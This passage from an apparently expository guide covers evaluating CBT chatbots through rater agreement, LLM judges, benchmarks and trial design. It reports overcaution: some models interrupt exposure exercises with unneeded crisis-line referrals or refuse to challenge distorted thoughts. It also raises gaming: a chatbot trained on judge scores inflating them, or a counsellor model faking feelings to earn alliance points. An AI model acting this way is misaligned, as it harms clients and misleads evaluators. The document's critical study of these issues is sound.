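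The comparison with human therapists also depends on the quality of the studies. Against the six studies with the best methods, the chatbot was not significantly worse (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations). Against the five of medium quality, it was significantly better, by 0.52 standard deviations. The overall gap must therefore come from the remaining six of the 17 studies, which had the weakest methods. These results don't show that the chatbot equals a good therapist either, because different raters scored the therapists, whose clients may have had harder problems.

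The raters knew they were rating a chatbot, and nobody knows whether that made them harsher or more lenient. Raters in an earlier study did not know they were rating a chatbot. *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes how Acevedo and colleagues asked 75 professionals to rate text sessions by an experienced psychiatrist and by ChatGPT. They consistently scored the psychiatrist higher. But one psychiatrist cannot represent all therapists, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by the time the study appeared.

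A second limit is that the CTS was made for recordings, where a rater can hear a sigh or a cold tone of voice. A transcript has only the words, and LLMs are very good at producing warm ones, which may explain some of the chatbot's lead on general skills. The students also had only one session each, so the ratings don't cover homework review or planning over several weeks.

Herbener himself points out that even a fair competence score doesn't measure benefit. How much the chatbot's weakness matters depends on whether Wampold is right about why techniques help.

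### Language models as raters of technique

Expert raters often take longer to review a session than the session lasted. Researchers have been automating this work for years, and *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* described an early system in 2021. The current approach is to give an LLM, called an LLM judge, the transcript and the scoring rules and ask it for a score.

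*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 116 short CBT conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. Two licensed CBT practitioners scored the conversations without knowing which model had played the therapist, so the judge's agreement with the humans can be compared, item by item, with the humans' agreement with each other. The judge in the last column is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, with examples of each skill in its instructions.

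| CTS item | Two humans, alpha | Two humans, rank correlation | Judge and humans, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | not reported |
| Key thoughts or behaviours | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
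| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CBT techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | not reported |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance. Spearman's rank correlation measures only how similarly two raters order the sessions. On guided discovery, the human raters had a rank correlation of 0.54 but an alpha of 0.23. They agreed fairly well on which sessions were better, but apparently disagreed about how many points each deserved.

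The judge's average rank correlation with the humans was 0.56. Huang and colleagues call this the average of all 11 items, but it matches the average of the nine in the last column. The humans' average correlation with each other on the same nine is 0.61. The judge's result is therefore decent, since it agreed with the humans nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but the humans' limited agreement restricts how high its correlation could be.

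The two missing items are guided discovery and CBT techniques, both central to CBT. Huang and colleagues dropped them because they kept only items on which the human raters agreed at least moderately. CBT techniques had an alpha of 0.35, just below the 0.37 of interpersonal effectiveness, which they kept. An evaluator who uses this judge unchanged will get no score for two of the five CBT-specific skills, and Herbener and Zachariae's chatbot was weak on skills of this kind.

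Rank correlations also don't measure whether a judge's scores fall on the correct side of the pass mark. A judge that gives every session eight points too many would still have a perfect rank correlation with the humans, but it would pass sessions that deserve only 32. Agreement with the humans also depends on the choice of model and instructions. On the understanding item, OpenAI's o3-mini had a rank correlation of −0.13 with the humans when it received examples, which means it tended slightly to rank sessions in the opposite order.

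Huang and colleagues then used the judge's scores as the reward for training a small chatbot. Its average CTS item score, as a fraction of the maximum, rose from 0.16 to 0.59 when rated by the judge and from 0.15 to 0.57 when rated by humans. This agreement is reassuring because a chatbot trained on a judge's scores could learn to raise those scores without getting better. If a developer has trained a product this way, the evaluator should use human raters, or at least a different judge.

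### Can a judge tell CBT from supportive talk?

A judge that gives high marks to every therapist who is kind and articulate can't measure technique. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with 102 transcripts from a randomised trial for people with serious mental illness, 57 of CBT sessions and 45 of supportive contact. The same therapist delivered both, so the judge couldn't succeed just by recognising one therapist's manner.

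The study used the CTS-Psy, a version of the scale adapted for psychosis, which has 60 yes-or-no questions grouped into ten skills. The judge, a small model that can run on a clinic's own computers, gave the CBT sessions significantly higher scores on four of the five CBT-specific skills: key thoughts, choice of intervention, homework and social skills training. Scores on the fifth, guided discovery, were also higher, but not significantly.

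The judge's failure to tell the two treatments apart on guided discovery may be partly a flaw in the judge and partly a result of how therapy works, since a supportive therapist also asks open questions and waits for the client to work things out. Herbener and Zachariae's chatbot did guided discovery poorly, and Huang and colleagues' experts couldn't score it consistently. An evaluator should have humans rate it and should treat a small difference as noise.

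The same judge's scores for social skills training also rose from an average of 1.30 out of 6 in weeks 1 to 6 to about 3.2 in weeks 7 and 8, when the treatment manual calls for that training. So the scores seem to reflect what therapists do. But telling CBT from something else is easier than telling good CBT from mediocre CBT, and the trial transcripts had no expert scores to check whether the judge can do the harder task.

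Pillai and colleagues had expert scores for 30 sessions from another trial. Two experts who rated the same ten sessions reached a kappa (agreement on yes-or-no questions after allowing for chance) of 0.71. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.46. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. When they gave it all 60 at once and let it answer before explaining, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the "yes" and "no" cases) was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When it took one skill at a time and had to find the relevant passages first, its balanced accuracy was 0.72.

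The CTS-Psy also lets raters mark a step as "appropriately omitted", which counts as a pass. Chatbot evaluators could borrow this option. Someone who opens a chatbot at midnight to get through a panic attack doesn't need an agenda, but a rater using the standard CTS would have to decide whether to lower the chatbot's score for not setting one.

### Alliance from a transcript

Technique is at least visible on the page. Alliance is partly a matter of what the client thinks, and she may not type it.

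The best test so far is *CARE*, the system that estimates alliance with a language model. Its data are 793 text-based online counselling sessions in Chinese, after which 82 clients filled in the short Working Alliance Inventory. Two counselling supervisors wrote reasons for each rating, with drafts from GPT-4o, and the developers trained a model on the ratings and reasons. They tested it only on clients whose sessions it had not seen. For most sessions, the counsellors had also filled in their own version of the questionnaire.

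| Correlation with clients' ratings | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The model matched clients' ratings better than the counsellors in the conversations did. The comparison was a little unfair, because the model had learned to predict clients' ratings, while the counsellors were only asked for their own.

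Even a correlation of 0.52 means that the predictions share only about 27% of their variation with clients' goal ratings. For goal and task, CARE was typically off by about one point on the 1 to 5 scale, about the same as guessing the average rating every time. For bond, the error was about 0.84 points, against 0.93 for guessing the average. CARE can therefore help to sort sessions into stronger and weaker, but its score for one session shouldn't replace the client's answer.

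The model made some of its mistakes when clients' words didn't match their behavior. One client arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and the model inferred a high level of respect. Another praised the earlier sessions and then gave shorter and shorter replies, and the model put too much weight on the praise.

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, asked an LLM to rate rapport in therapy transcripts, using four bond items from the observer version of the inventory. Its ratings agreed well with the average ratings of six trained students, who were not clinicians (an ICC of 0.81). The ICC for the students' average was itself 0.72, which works out at only about 0.30 for any one student, so a single person's rating of rapport is mostly noise.

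Using a newer or more expensive model made little difference to agreement with humans when Chen and colleagues compared six models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.8. Overall agreement across all the qualities the models rated stayed between 0.71 and 0.80.

Chen and colleagues then tested, across 1,573 sessions with 37 clients, whether clients disclosed more after a session with high rapport, as they should if a good bond makes people more open. Clients did not (a coefficient of −0.003, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.012). They did disclose slightly more right after the therapist showed empathy or asked an exploratory question (a coefficient of 0.086 for each). Chen and colleagues suspect that the rapport scores reflected what an observer sees and not what the client felt, and note that the two are only weakly related. Or rapport in one session may have little to do with disclosure in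 the next. The study can't tell these explanations apart because the transcripts came without clients' own ratings.

Some automated systems score the alliance by measuring how similar each sentence in a session is to the statements in an alliance questionnaire. In *COMPASS 2.0*, Lin (2026) re-examined his earlier system of this type and found that it hardly distinguished a statement from its opposite. One example sentence had a similarity of 0.68 to a positive statement about the alliance and 0.71 to its reverse. Across 786 therapy sessions, the amount of talk about relationships explained 91% of the variation in clients' bond scores. A client who spent an hour explaining why she couldn't trust her therapist might therefore have received much the same score as one who trusted him completely.

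Lin's replacement checks whether a sentence supports or contradicts each statement. In one collection of counselling sessions, a good session had a 68% chance of outscoring a poor one. In another the figure was 55%, where chance would give 50%. Neither collection had alliance ratings, so even the better result is about general quality. Before trusting any alliance judge, an evaluator can have it score a transcript and a copy in which the client's "that really helped" is changed to "that really didn't help". If the score barely changes, the judge is measuring the topic rather than the alliance.

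### Why an observer can miss what the client feels

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has slept badly since his divorce. It suggests a fixed bedtime, he writes "ok thanks, will try", and the conversation ends. A rater sees the man politely accept the suggestion and gives good marks for tasks and bond. But the man wanted to talk about the divorce, doesn't intend to try the bedtime, and thanked the chatbot out of habit. He would give it a low score for agreement on goals, which the rater can't tell from the transcript.

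Observers can notice that a chatbot never asked what the user wanted, or agreed to everything, even when a satisfied user rates it highly. When the two ratings differ, neither is automatically right, because observers rate behaviour while users rate their own experience.

CARE, Chen and colleagues' method and Lin's are all based on sessions with human counsellors, and there are several reasons to doubt that they carry over to chatbots. Counsellors differ in how often they express warmth, so a judge can learn to associate warm phrases with a strong bond. Chatbots express warmth in nearly every message, so a judge that relies on those phrases will rate nearly every conversation highly.

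Users may also behave differently with a chatbot. Someone who wouldn't walk out on a counsellor will close an app mid-sentence, perhaps out of annoyance or because her bus has arrived. A judge that has learned to treat client politeness as a sign of respect has no basis for interpreting politeness toward a program.

The hardest problem is that the same sentence may work differently when a machine produces it. If Herbener and Damholdt are right about the genuineness gap, identical transcripts from a therapist and a chatbot could reflect alliances of different strength, and a judge who reads only the transcripts could not detect the difference.

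These are reasons to test a judge on chatbot conversations. The evaluator can collect about 100 conversations, each with the user's own WAI-SR score, and correlate those scores with the judge's. CARE's correlations of about 0.5 are a fair target. With 100 users, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47. The whole interval is below 0.5, so this result would show that the judge is doing worse than it did with human counsellors.

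### A rating procedure

An evaluator who has to rate a CBT chatbot from its transcripts could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the items beforehand.** If conversations are short, raters need a rule for agenda and homework, such as the "appropriately omitted" answer. If the product doesn't claim to deliver CBT, the CBT-specific items make little sense.

2. **Draw conversations at random.** Developers tend to supply good examples, and abandoned conversations are the ones they leave out. A trial of CBT for delusions, *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions*, recorded its sessions and had raters score one in five, chosen at random. A chatbot's evaluator can do the same from the server logs and note the version of the model.

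3. **Mix in human sessions.** Raters' standards drift, and a chatbot's 38 means more if the same raters gave trained therapists 41 that month. Human sessions conducted in writing are best, because transcribed speech gives itself away. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) is an early example, in which three licensed psychologists rated sessions by human peer counsellors alongside an LLM's. The peers drifted into small talk and talked about themselves, so the choice of humans affects how good the chatbot looks. To show that a chatbot is as good as therapists takes many more sessions than most evaluators can afford. Detecting a gap as small as 2.2 points would need about 180 from each side. Twenty or thirty are enough to check the raters.

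4. **Hide which is which, and check.** Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, had clinicians rate written replies blind. It helps to remove names, time stamps and phrases such as "as an AI", and to ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each session. If they are right much more than half the time, the evaluator should report that the blinding failed.

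5. **Use two raters who work separately.** The delusions trial gave its raters ten hours of training and had two of them score the same 13 recordings, with an ICC of 0.77. Chatbot raters should both score at least that many sessions, and preferably all of them, since the average of two scores is more reliable than one. The evaluator then reports the ICC for the total, alpha for each item, and kappa for whether sessions passed.

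6. **Bring in an LLM judge last.** It should score the sessions that humans have already scored, one skill at a time, quoting evidence before it gives a mark. Only then can it go through the remaining thousands.

7. **Ask the users.** Each user whose conversation goes to the raters should fill in the WAI-SR straight afterwards. The raters shouldn't see the answers until they have finished.

Step 5 includes kappa because two raters can often agree by chance. Suppose they agree on whether a session passed in 40 of 50 cases, or 80%. If each rater passes half of the sessions, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. If each passes 45 of the 50, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero. In the second case the raters agree mostly because they both pass nearly every session, so their agreement is no evidence that either can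 recognise a poor one.

The evaluator can also use the human scores to correct the judge's scores, as Pillai and colleagues did for 288 sessions that no expert had rated. As a simplified example, suppose the judge marks 70% of the criteria as met across the unrated sessions. On the sessions that experts did rate, the judge marks 66% as met and the experts mark 58%. The judge's figure is 8 points too high, so the better estimate for the unrated sessions is 62%. The correction can be large, since one of the models Pillai and colleagues tested was off by about 24 to 28 points when it gave its verdict before looking for evidence. The confidence interval has to reflect the small number of expert ratings, and their method accounts for this.

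The correction works for average scores but not for individual conversations. A judge's bias may also change from one version of a chatbot to the next, so evaluators need a few dozen new human ratings after each major update.

When the users' alliance scores come in, the evaluator should start with the conversations where they differ most from the raters' scores. If raters scored a conversation 4.5 for bond and the user scored it 2, the evaluator can ask the user what went wrong. The answer may be something the raters couldn't have seen in the transcript. But if the user said what they wanted in their first message and the chatbot ignored it, the raters missed it too, and their instructions need changing.

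## Reading benchmarks and seeing what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test material with a scoring rule, so anyone can run a new model through it and compare the score with earlier ones. Mental health benchmarks differ mainly in what the model has to respond to, which may be an exam question, a written description of someone's problem, or a simulated client (a language model playing a person seeking help). Real users rarely take part, so an evaluator has to work out which parts of therapy the score could reflect.

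### Knowledge questions

Knowledge benchmarks ask questions with one correct answer, often multiple choice. An item might ask how long excessive worry must last before a clinician can diagnose generalised anxiety disorder (six months, in the American diagnostic manual). These tests are inexpensive to run, and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. A failing score is informative, because a chatbot with the facts wrong will eventually mislead somebody. A passing score is much less informative, because a model could name all four steps of cognitive restructuring and still tell AB, who feared a panic attack outdoors, that she'll be fine.

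In *AI meets psychology*, Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025) rated models on parts of a therapist's work rather than just recall. The models did better on structured tasks, such as deciding how long a session should be or discussing how to set goals, than on reasoning about a whole case or carrying out a treatment. Even within this evaluation, a good score on the structured tasks was a poor guide to performance on the others.

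### Single replies

Other benchmarks show the model one message from a person in difficulty and score its reply. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 such messages from three counselling datasets and had nine models answer each one. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies to 1,000 of the messages from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing the source of each reply. GPT-4o had the highest average (4.76) and Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, the lowest (3.64).

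One of the seven attributes is helpfulness, defined as the capacity to reduce distress. The experts could only predict this, because the people who wrote the messages never saw the replies.

Badawi and colleagues then had four LLM judges rate the same replies, to find out when a judge can stand in for the experts:

| Attribute | Experts' averages, worst to best model | Judges' consistency with experts (ICC) | Judges' average minus experts' |
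|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Helpfulness | 3.20 to 4.72 | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Understanding | 4.07 to 4.89 | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 4.08 to 4.89 | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

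The judges overrated empathy most, by more than half a point on a five-point scale. They were least consistent with the experts on safety and relevance, and Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging these takes clinical expertise that the judges lack. For safety, another possible reason is that the experts gave all nine models nearly full marks (second column), so there was little difference between models for a judge to detect. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't use these judges to decide which of two chatbots is safer.

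Even an ICC of 0.9 means only that a judge ranks nine models much as the experts do, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before they calculated agreement. For a single reply, the judges' empathy scores typically differed from the experts' by more than a point. The confidence intervals for empathy are also wide, because nine models is a small sample. One judge with an ICC of 0.84 had an interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

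Some researchers instead ask the public to rate replies. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 users and 23 licensed therapists found LLM replies to real patients' questions clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' replies. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues tried to score common factors directly in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025). They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and collected replies from 13 experts and ChatGPT. 830 Americans rated the replies on five statements, one each for alliance, empathy, expectations, cultural competence and the qualities of a good therapist.

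ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the experts 26.12 on a total that runs from 5 to 35. Hatch and colleagues call this difference large, though it is about a third of a point per statement. Only one statement measured alliance, that the reply "understands the speaker", and it doesn't cover goals or tasks. The raters were onlookers, so they were judging how a reply would seem to them if they were in the speaker's place.

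The difference was much bigger when replies were grouped by who raters believed had written them. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.46, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.78. Perhaps people mark a reply down when they think a machine wrote it, or perhaps they guess "machine" when they dislike a reply. Hatch and colleagues noticed the pattern afterwards and did not randomly assign what raters were told about authorship, so they can't separate the two explanations. If the first is even partly right, blind ratings overstate how well users will receive a chatbot, because users know they are talking to one.

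Some rubrics exclude the therapeutic relationship from the start. The 2025 study *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* took its criteria from a list of 14 techniques of therapeutic communication and dropped five as unsuitable for chat, including establishing a genuine therapeutic relationship.

Counting what a reply does can be more informative than asking whether it is good. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots the same two scripts, each five or six messages long. One client was caught between his girlfriend and his family, and the other was depressed and became suicidal. Two raters then labelled what each reply did:

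| Average number of times per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots also wrote about three and a half times as many words. Therapists who read the chatbots' replies liked the validation, but complained that the chatbots gave advice before they had enough information about the situation and didn't ask what the client thought of it. In Bordin's terms, the chatbots proposed tasks without seeking the client's agreement. A rubric for empathy and guidance would probably reward such replies.

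The counts are out of date because the chatbots are from May 2024, but any evaluator can repeat the count on a current model. Using newer models would not remove a limit of the design. The client's next message was the same whatever the reply, so even an excellent question from a therapist went unanswered.

### Conversations with simulated clients

Some benchmarks use a simulated client that can reply to the chatbot. Of these, *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to an evaluator interested in alliance, because one of its five scores covers collaboration and ruptures. A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the alliance, and resolving it within the therapy is called repair. *MindEval*'s developers all work for Sword Health, a health company.

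Each client starts as a list of attributes, which a language model turns into a four-paragraph life story. One is a dental assistant who lives alone with a cat, wakes at three every morning and worries about money. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays the client. The model under test knows the basic facts but not the story, and the two exchange 20 messages, about as much as a person would manage in 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 6 on each axis:

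- clinical accuracy and competence
- ethical and professional conduct
- assessment and response, meaning whether the chatbot understood the client and adapted
- therapeutic relationship and alliance
- communication problems typical of AI, such as stock phrases, empty validation or invented details.

A chatbot scores 1 or 2 for alliance if it runs the conversation without the client's input, fosters dependence, or ignores signs of a rupture. To score 5 or 6, it must treat the client as an active partner, offer balanced options, and notice and repair subtle strains. These criteria cover much of what Brünahl and colleagues found missing from chatbots, and they count against a chatbot that merely agrees.

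Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models on 50 clients each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall average (3.83) and a small Qwen model the lowest (2.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 tied for the highest alliance score (4.03), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.66) and GPT-5 (3.62). Scores fell when conversations lasted 40 messages instead of 20. Newer models have since replaced most of the leaders, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

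Pombal and colleagues conclude from the low scores that even the best models are probably unsuitable for mental health care. The scores alone can't support that conclusion because no human therapists took the same test. The judge also had instructions to treat 5s and 6s as rare and to expect most conversations to score between 2 and 4. Its guidelines described high scores as common for professional conduct and low scores as common for AI-specific problems, and the results followed both patterns. But Pombal and colleagues chose this judge because the spread of its scores was closest to the psychologists'. The same instructions applied to all 12 models, so comparisons between models are safer than the absolute scores.

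Four psychologists rated 60 conversations as a check on the judge. When two chatbots had talked to the same client, the judge and the psychologists' average agreed on which had done better 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pairs of psychologists agreed between 53% and 76% of the time. So the judge is about as good as one more psychologist, which is an achievement, but psychologists don't agree much on this task. These figures are for the average of all five axes, and agreement varied by axis, so an evaluator who wants only the alliance score should look up the agreement for that axis.

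Alliance scores also depend on which model plays the simulated clients. When GPT-5 played them instead of Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet's score rose from 3.66 to 3.94 and GPT-5's fell from 3.62 to 3.38. The gap between the two chatbots grew from 0.04 to 0.56 points, although only the clients had changed.

The rupture criterion has hardly been tested. Pombal and colleagues told the simulated clients not to agree by default and gave them sample objections. The psychologists still found that the clients opened up quickly and accepted suggestions immediately, and one doubted that the conversations contained any big ruptures that needed repair. A chatbot can't show that it repairs ruptures if none occur, so the published alliance scores mostly reflect how collaborative its messages sound when the client is cooperative.

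### What a score for content cannot see

Consider the woman who writes to a chatbot at night about whether to resign. A benchmark could score every message the chatbot sends her, and most of what her alliance and her recovery consist of would still be missing:

| Whether she | A transcript can show that | To find out, an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| feels understood | the chatbot summed up her problem correctly | her own rating |
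| agrees with the goal | it asked what she wanted | her answers to the goal questions |
| does the exercise | it proposed one and she typed "ok" | the finished worksheet, or her report |
| returns after a strain | it apologised and changed course | usage records for the following days |
| improves | she said she felt better | repeated symptom scores and a comparison group |

Replacing the real client with a simulated one adds replies to the transcript but doesn't fill in the right-hand column. The simulated client has no job to resign from, and when it writes that it feels understood, it is generating text that such a person might plausibly write. It does the exercise only if somebody writes that into the next session. Better models will make these clients more lifelike and, with luck, more stubborn. But the evaluation is supposed to discover how real people respond to a particular chatbot,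 and a simulation can only reproduce the assumptions about those responses already built into its model.

Even symptom scores can come from simulated users. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues in which 34.4% of simulated users' conversations with popular character chatbots led to psychological deterioration, as measured by tests that included the PHQ-9. That is a good reason to read those conversations, but it doesn't show that a third of real users would get worse.

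Simulated clients are useful for putting a chatbot in situations that would be unethical or slow to arrange with patients. An evaluator can instruct the client to object in its sixth message that the exercises feel like school, and then check whether the chatbot asks about the objection. This tests the chatbot's part in repairing the alliance, but testing how users respond requires real users.

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a simulated alliance score can differ from actual alliance. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people resolve mixed feelings about changing a habit. GPT-3.5 played 96 clients who smoked or were obese, and it also rated the conversations, partly on a 17-item form labelled "working alliance". The researchers then trained the counsellor to produce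 replies that led to higher ratings. After seven rounds, the best version scored 3.78 on this form, up from 3.39.

None of the 17 items covers goals or tasks. Four are about the therapist's self-disclosure, such as whether it "shared its feelings with me". Seven are about its manner, such as whether it seemed relaxed, took charge and had no trouble finding words. The other six are about understanding, acceptance and closeness, so at most they cover the bond. The counsellor could therefore have improved its score on this form without finding out whether the client wanted to stop smoking.

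The program could also have improved its alliance score by pretending to have feelings. This benchmark gives points to a program that tells the client when it is happy or sad, but the same statement would lower its conduct score on MindEval, whose guidelines give "I feel" as an example of a serious ethical problem. Baruch and colleagues report only a moderate correlation between their automated rater and human assessments.

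### Warm replies that break the treatment

Scoring warmth alone can also hide mistakes in technique. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. In its central exercise, the client recounts the traumatic memory in the present tense and stays with the distress, while the therapist says little and regularly asks for a distress rating. The theory behind the treatment is that clients have to learn they can bear the memory without being soothed.

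In one of the 250 scenarios, a client describes sitting frozen in a car that has spun to face oncoming traffic. The reference answer only asks for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client that they were safe in the room, and suggested feeling their feet on the floor and contacting the emergency services if they couldn't cope. In this treatment that reply is an error because it teaches the client to escape from the memory, though an untrained reader may well think it kinder.

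Three LLM judges scored each reply from 0 to 1. The largest group of scenarios, 175 of the 250, had signs that the client's state was getting worse:

| Model | Acknowledged the distress | Therapeutically appropriate | Followed the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

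A benchmark with only the first column would have shown almost no faults. The most common fault was interrupting the memory to calm the client. In 274 cases the reply inappropriately brought up crisis lines or emergency services, and in 49 cases Gemini treated the memory as a current emergency.

The scores depended heavily on which model judged the replies. GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 0.90 for appropriateness, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 0.52. Suhas and colleagues found that Opus tended to recognise the exposure exercise and GPT-5.4 tended to rate the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. No human clinicians checked either model's ratings. The paper's most dramatic claim is that performance collapses when the client is at immediate risk. That claim rests on six scenarios, and the paper gives two different appropriateness scores for Sonnet at that risk level (0.72 and 0.33).

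The title attributes the failures to safety training, which is plausible but untested, since the study included no version of a model without it. Suhas and colleagues also list refusals to challenge distorted thoughts about self-harm among the failures, but don't report how many there were. The nearest evidence comes from their second test, on cognitive restructuring. When they added talk of self-harm to 29 routine exercises, GPT-OSS-20B gave complete answers 71% of the time, down from 92%. Sometimes it challenged the client's thought but left out the more balanced alternative.

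In the same 29 exercises, Sonnet usually finished the task but often added a check on the client's safety. Suhas and colleagues count these checks as interference, which is debatable. Most therapists who heard a client mention thoughts of self-harm would probably stop to ask about them, and Scholich and colleagues' therapists criticised the chatbots for asking too little about suicidal plans. Whether a safety check is an error depends on the exercise and on what the client has just said, so the scoring rule has to account for both.

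### Auditing a benchmark

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot scored 4.2 for therapeutic alliance on MindEval, higher than any model in the original paper. An evaluator can ask the following questions about this or any other benchmark result.

1. Who was the chatbot talking to? Here it was a language model playing 50 clients, so the score describes the chatbot's messages and no user's experience.

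2. Which questions make up the score? MindEval's alliance axis covers collaboration and ruptures. Baruch and colleagues' form has almost the same name and covers neither, so it is worth reading the items themselves.

3. Could the chatbot have failed? The evaluator can read 20 of the conversations and count the clients who objected to anything. If only two did, the chatbot's handling of ruptures remains more or less untested.

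4. Does a kind but wrong reply lose points? The evaluator can insert one, such as a soothing message in the middle of an exposure exercise, and score the conversation again. If the score stays the same, the judge is rewarding tone.

5. How well do the judge and human experts agree on this particular score? Agreement on an average of five axes, or on the ranking of nine models, doesn't show that the judge can rate alliance in one conversation.

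6. How easily does the score move? The company's lead over the best earlier models is 0.17 points, and Claude Sonnet's alliance score moved by 0.28 when a different model played the clients. The company should also disclose whether it used the rubric or the judge in training, as the developers of TherapyGym did with theirs.

7. How did human therapists score on the same test? Without that comparison, nobody knows whether 4.2 is good.

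8. Has anyone compared the scores with real users' answers? The company could give the WAI-SR to users of two versions of its chatbot and see whether the version that wins on MindEval also wins with them.

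## Designing a trial that can separate alliance from technique

Finding out whether the alliance or the technique made people better takes a randomised trial, because alliance scores and transcript ratings can't show this. What the trial can show depends largely on its comparator, which is whatever the control group receives. If people using a chatbot improve more than people on a waiting list, the chatbot probably helped, but the reason could be anything from the exercises to the daily reminders. If they improve more than people using an equally friendly chatbot that sets no exercises, the exercises are the likely reason.

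### A waiting list

The Therabot trial is the best-known example of this design. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The waiting-list group got Therabot after eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

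The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog post about the trial, gives the average changes in PHQ-9 scores:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms in the Therabot group alone. The waiting-list group's scores fell by 4.22 points over the same eight weeks, so more than half of the Therabot group's 7.93-point drop would probably have happened without the chatbot. The remaining 3.7 points are still substantial, at about 0.6 standard deviations. However, a waiting list can exaggerate a benefit, because people who know that treatment is coming may put off looking for other help.

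The Therabot trial can't show which part of the treatment helped. Users got CBT, about six hours of conversation on average, a daily prompt, and a chatbot that was available at any hour. Participants also knew whether they had the new treatment or were on the waiting list. Staff contacted users 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. The researchers suggest that Therabot succeeded because it drew on established therapies, was always available and could converse freely. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial could have had the same result if only one of them was right.

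The alliance score also can't show whether alliance or technique produced the improvement. Users rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, close to the norm for outpatients, but the standard deviation was 1.27, which is wide for a scale from 1 to 5. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one user in six gave a rating below 2.3. The waiting-list group had no alliance to rate, so the trial can't test whether a group with a weaker alliance improves less. Heinz and colleagues say that future trials need an active control, meaning a control group that also receives some intervention, and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

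### Usual care, or a book

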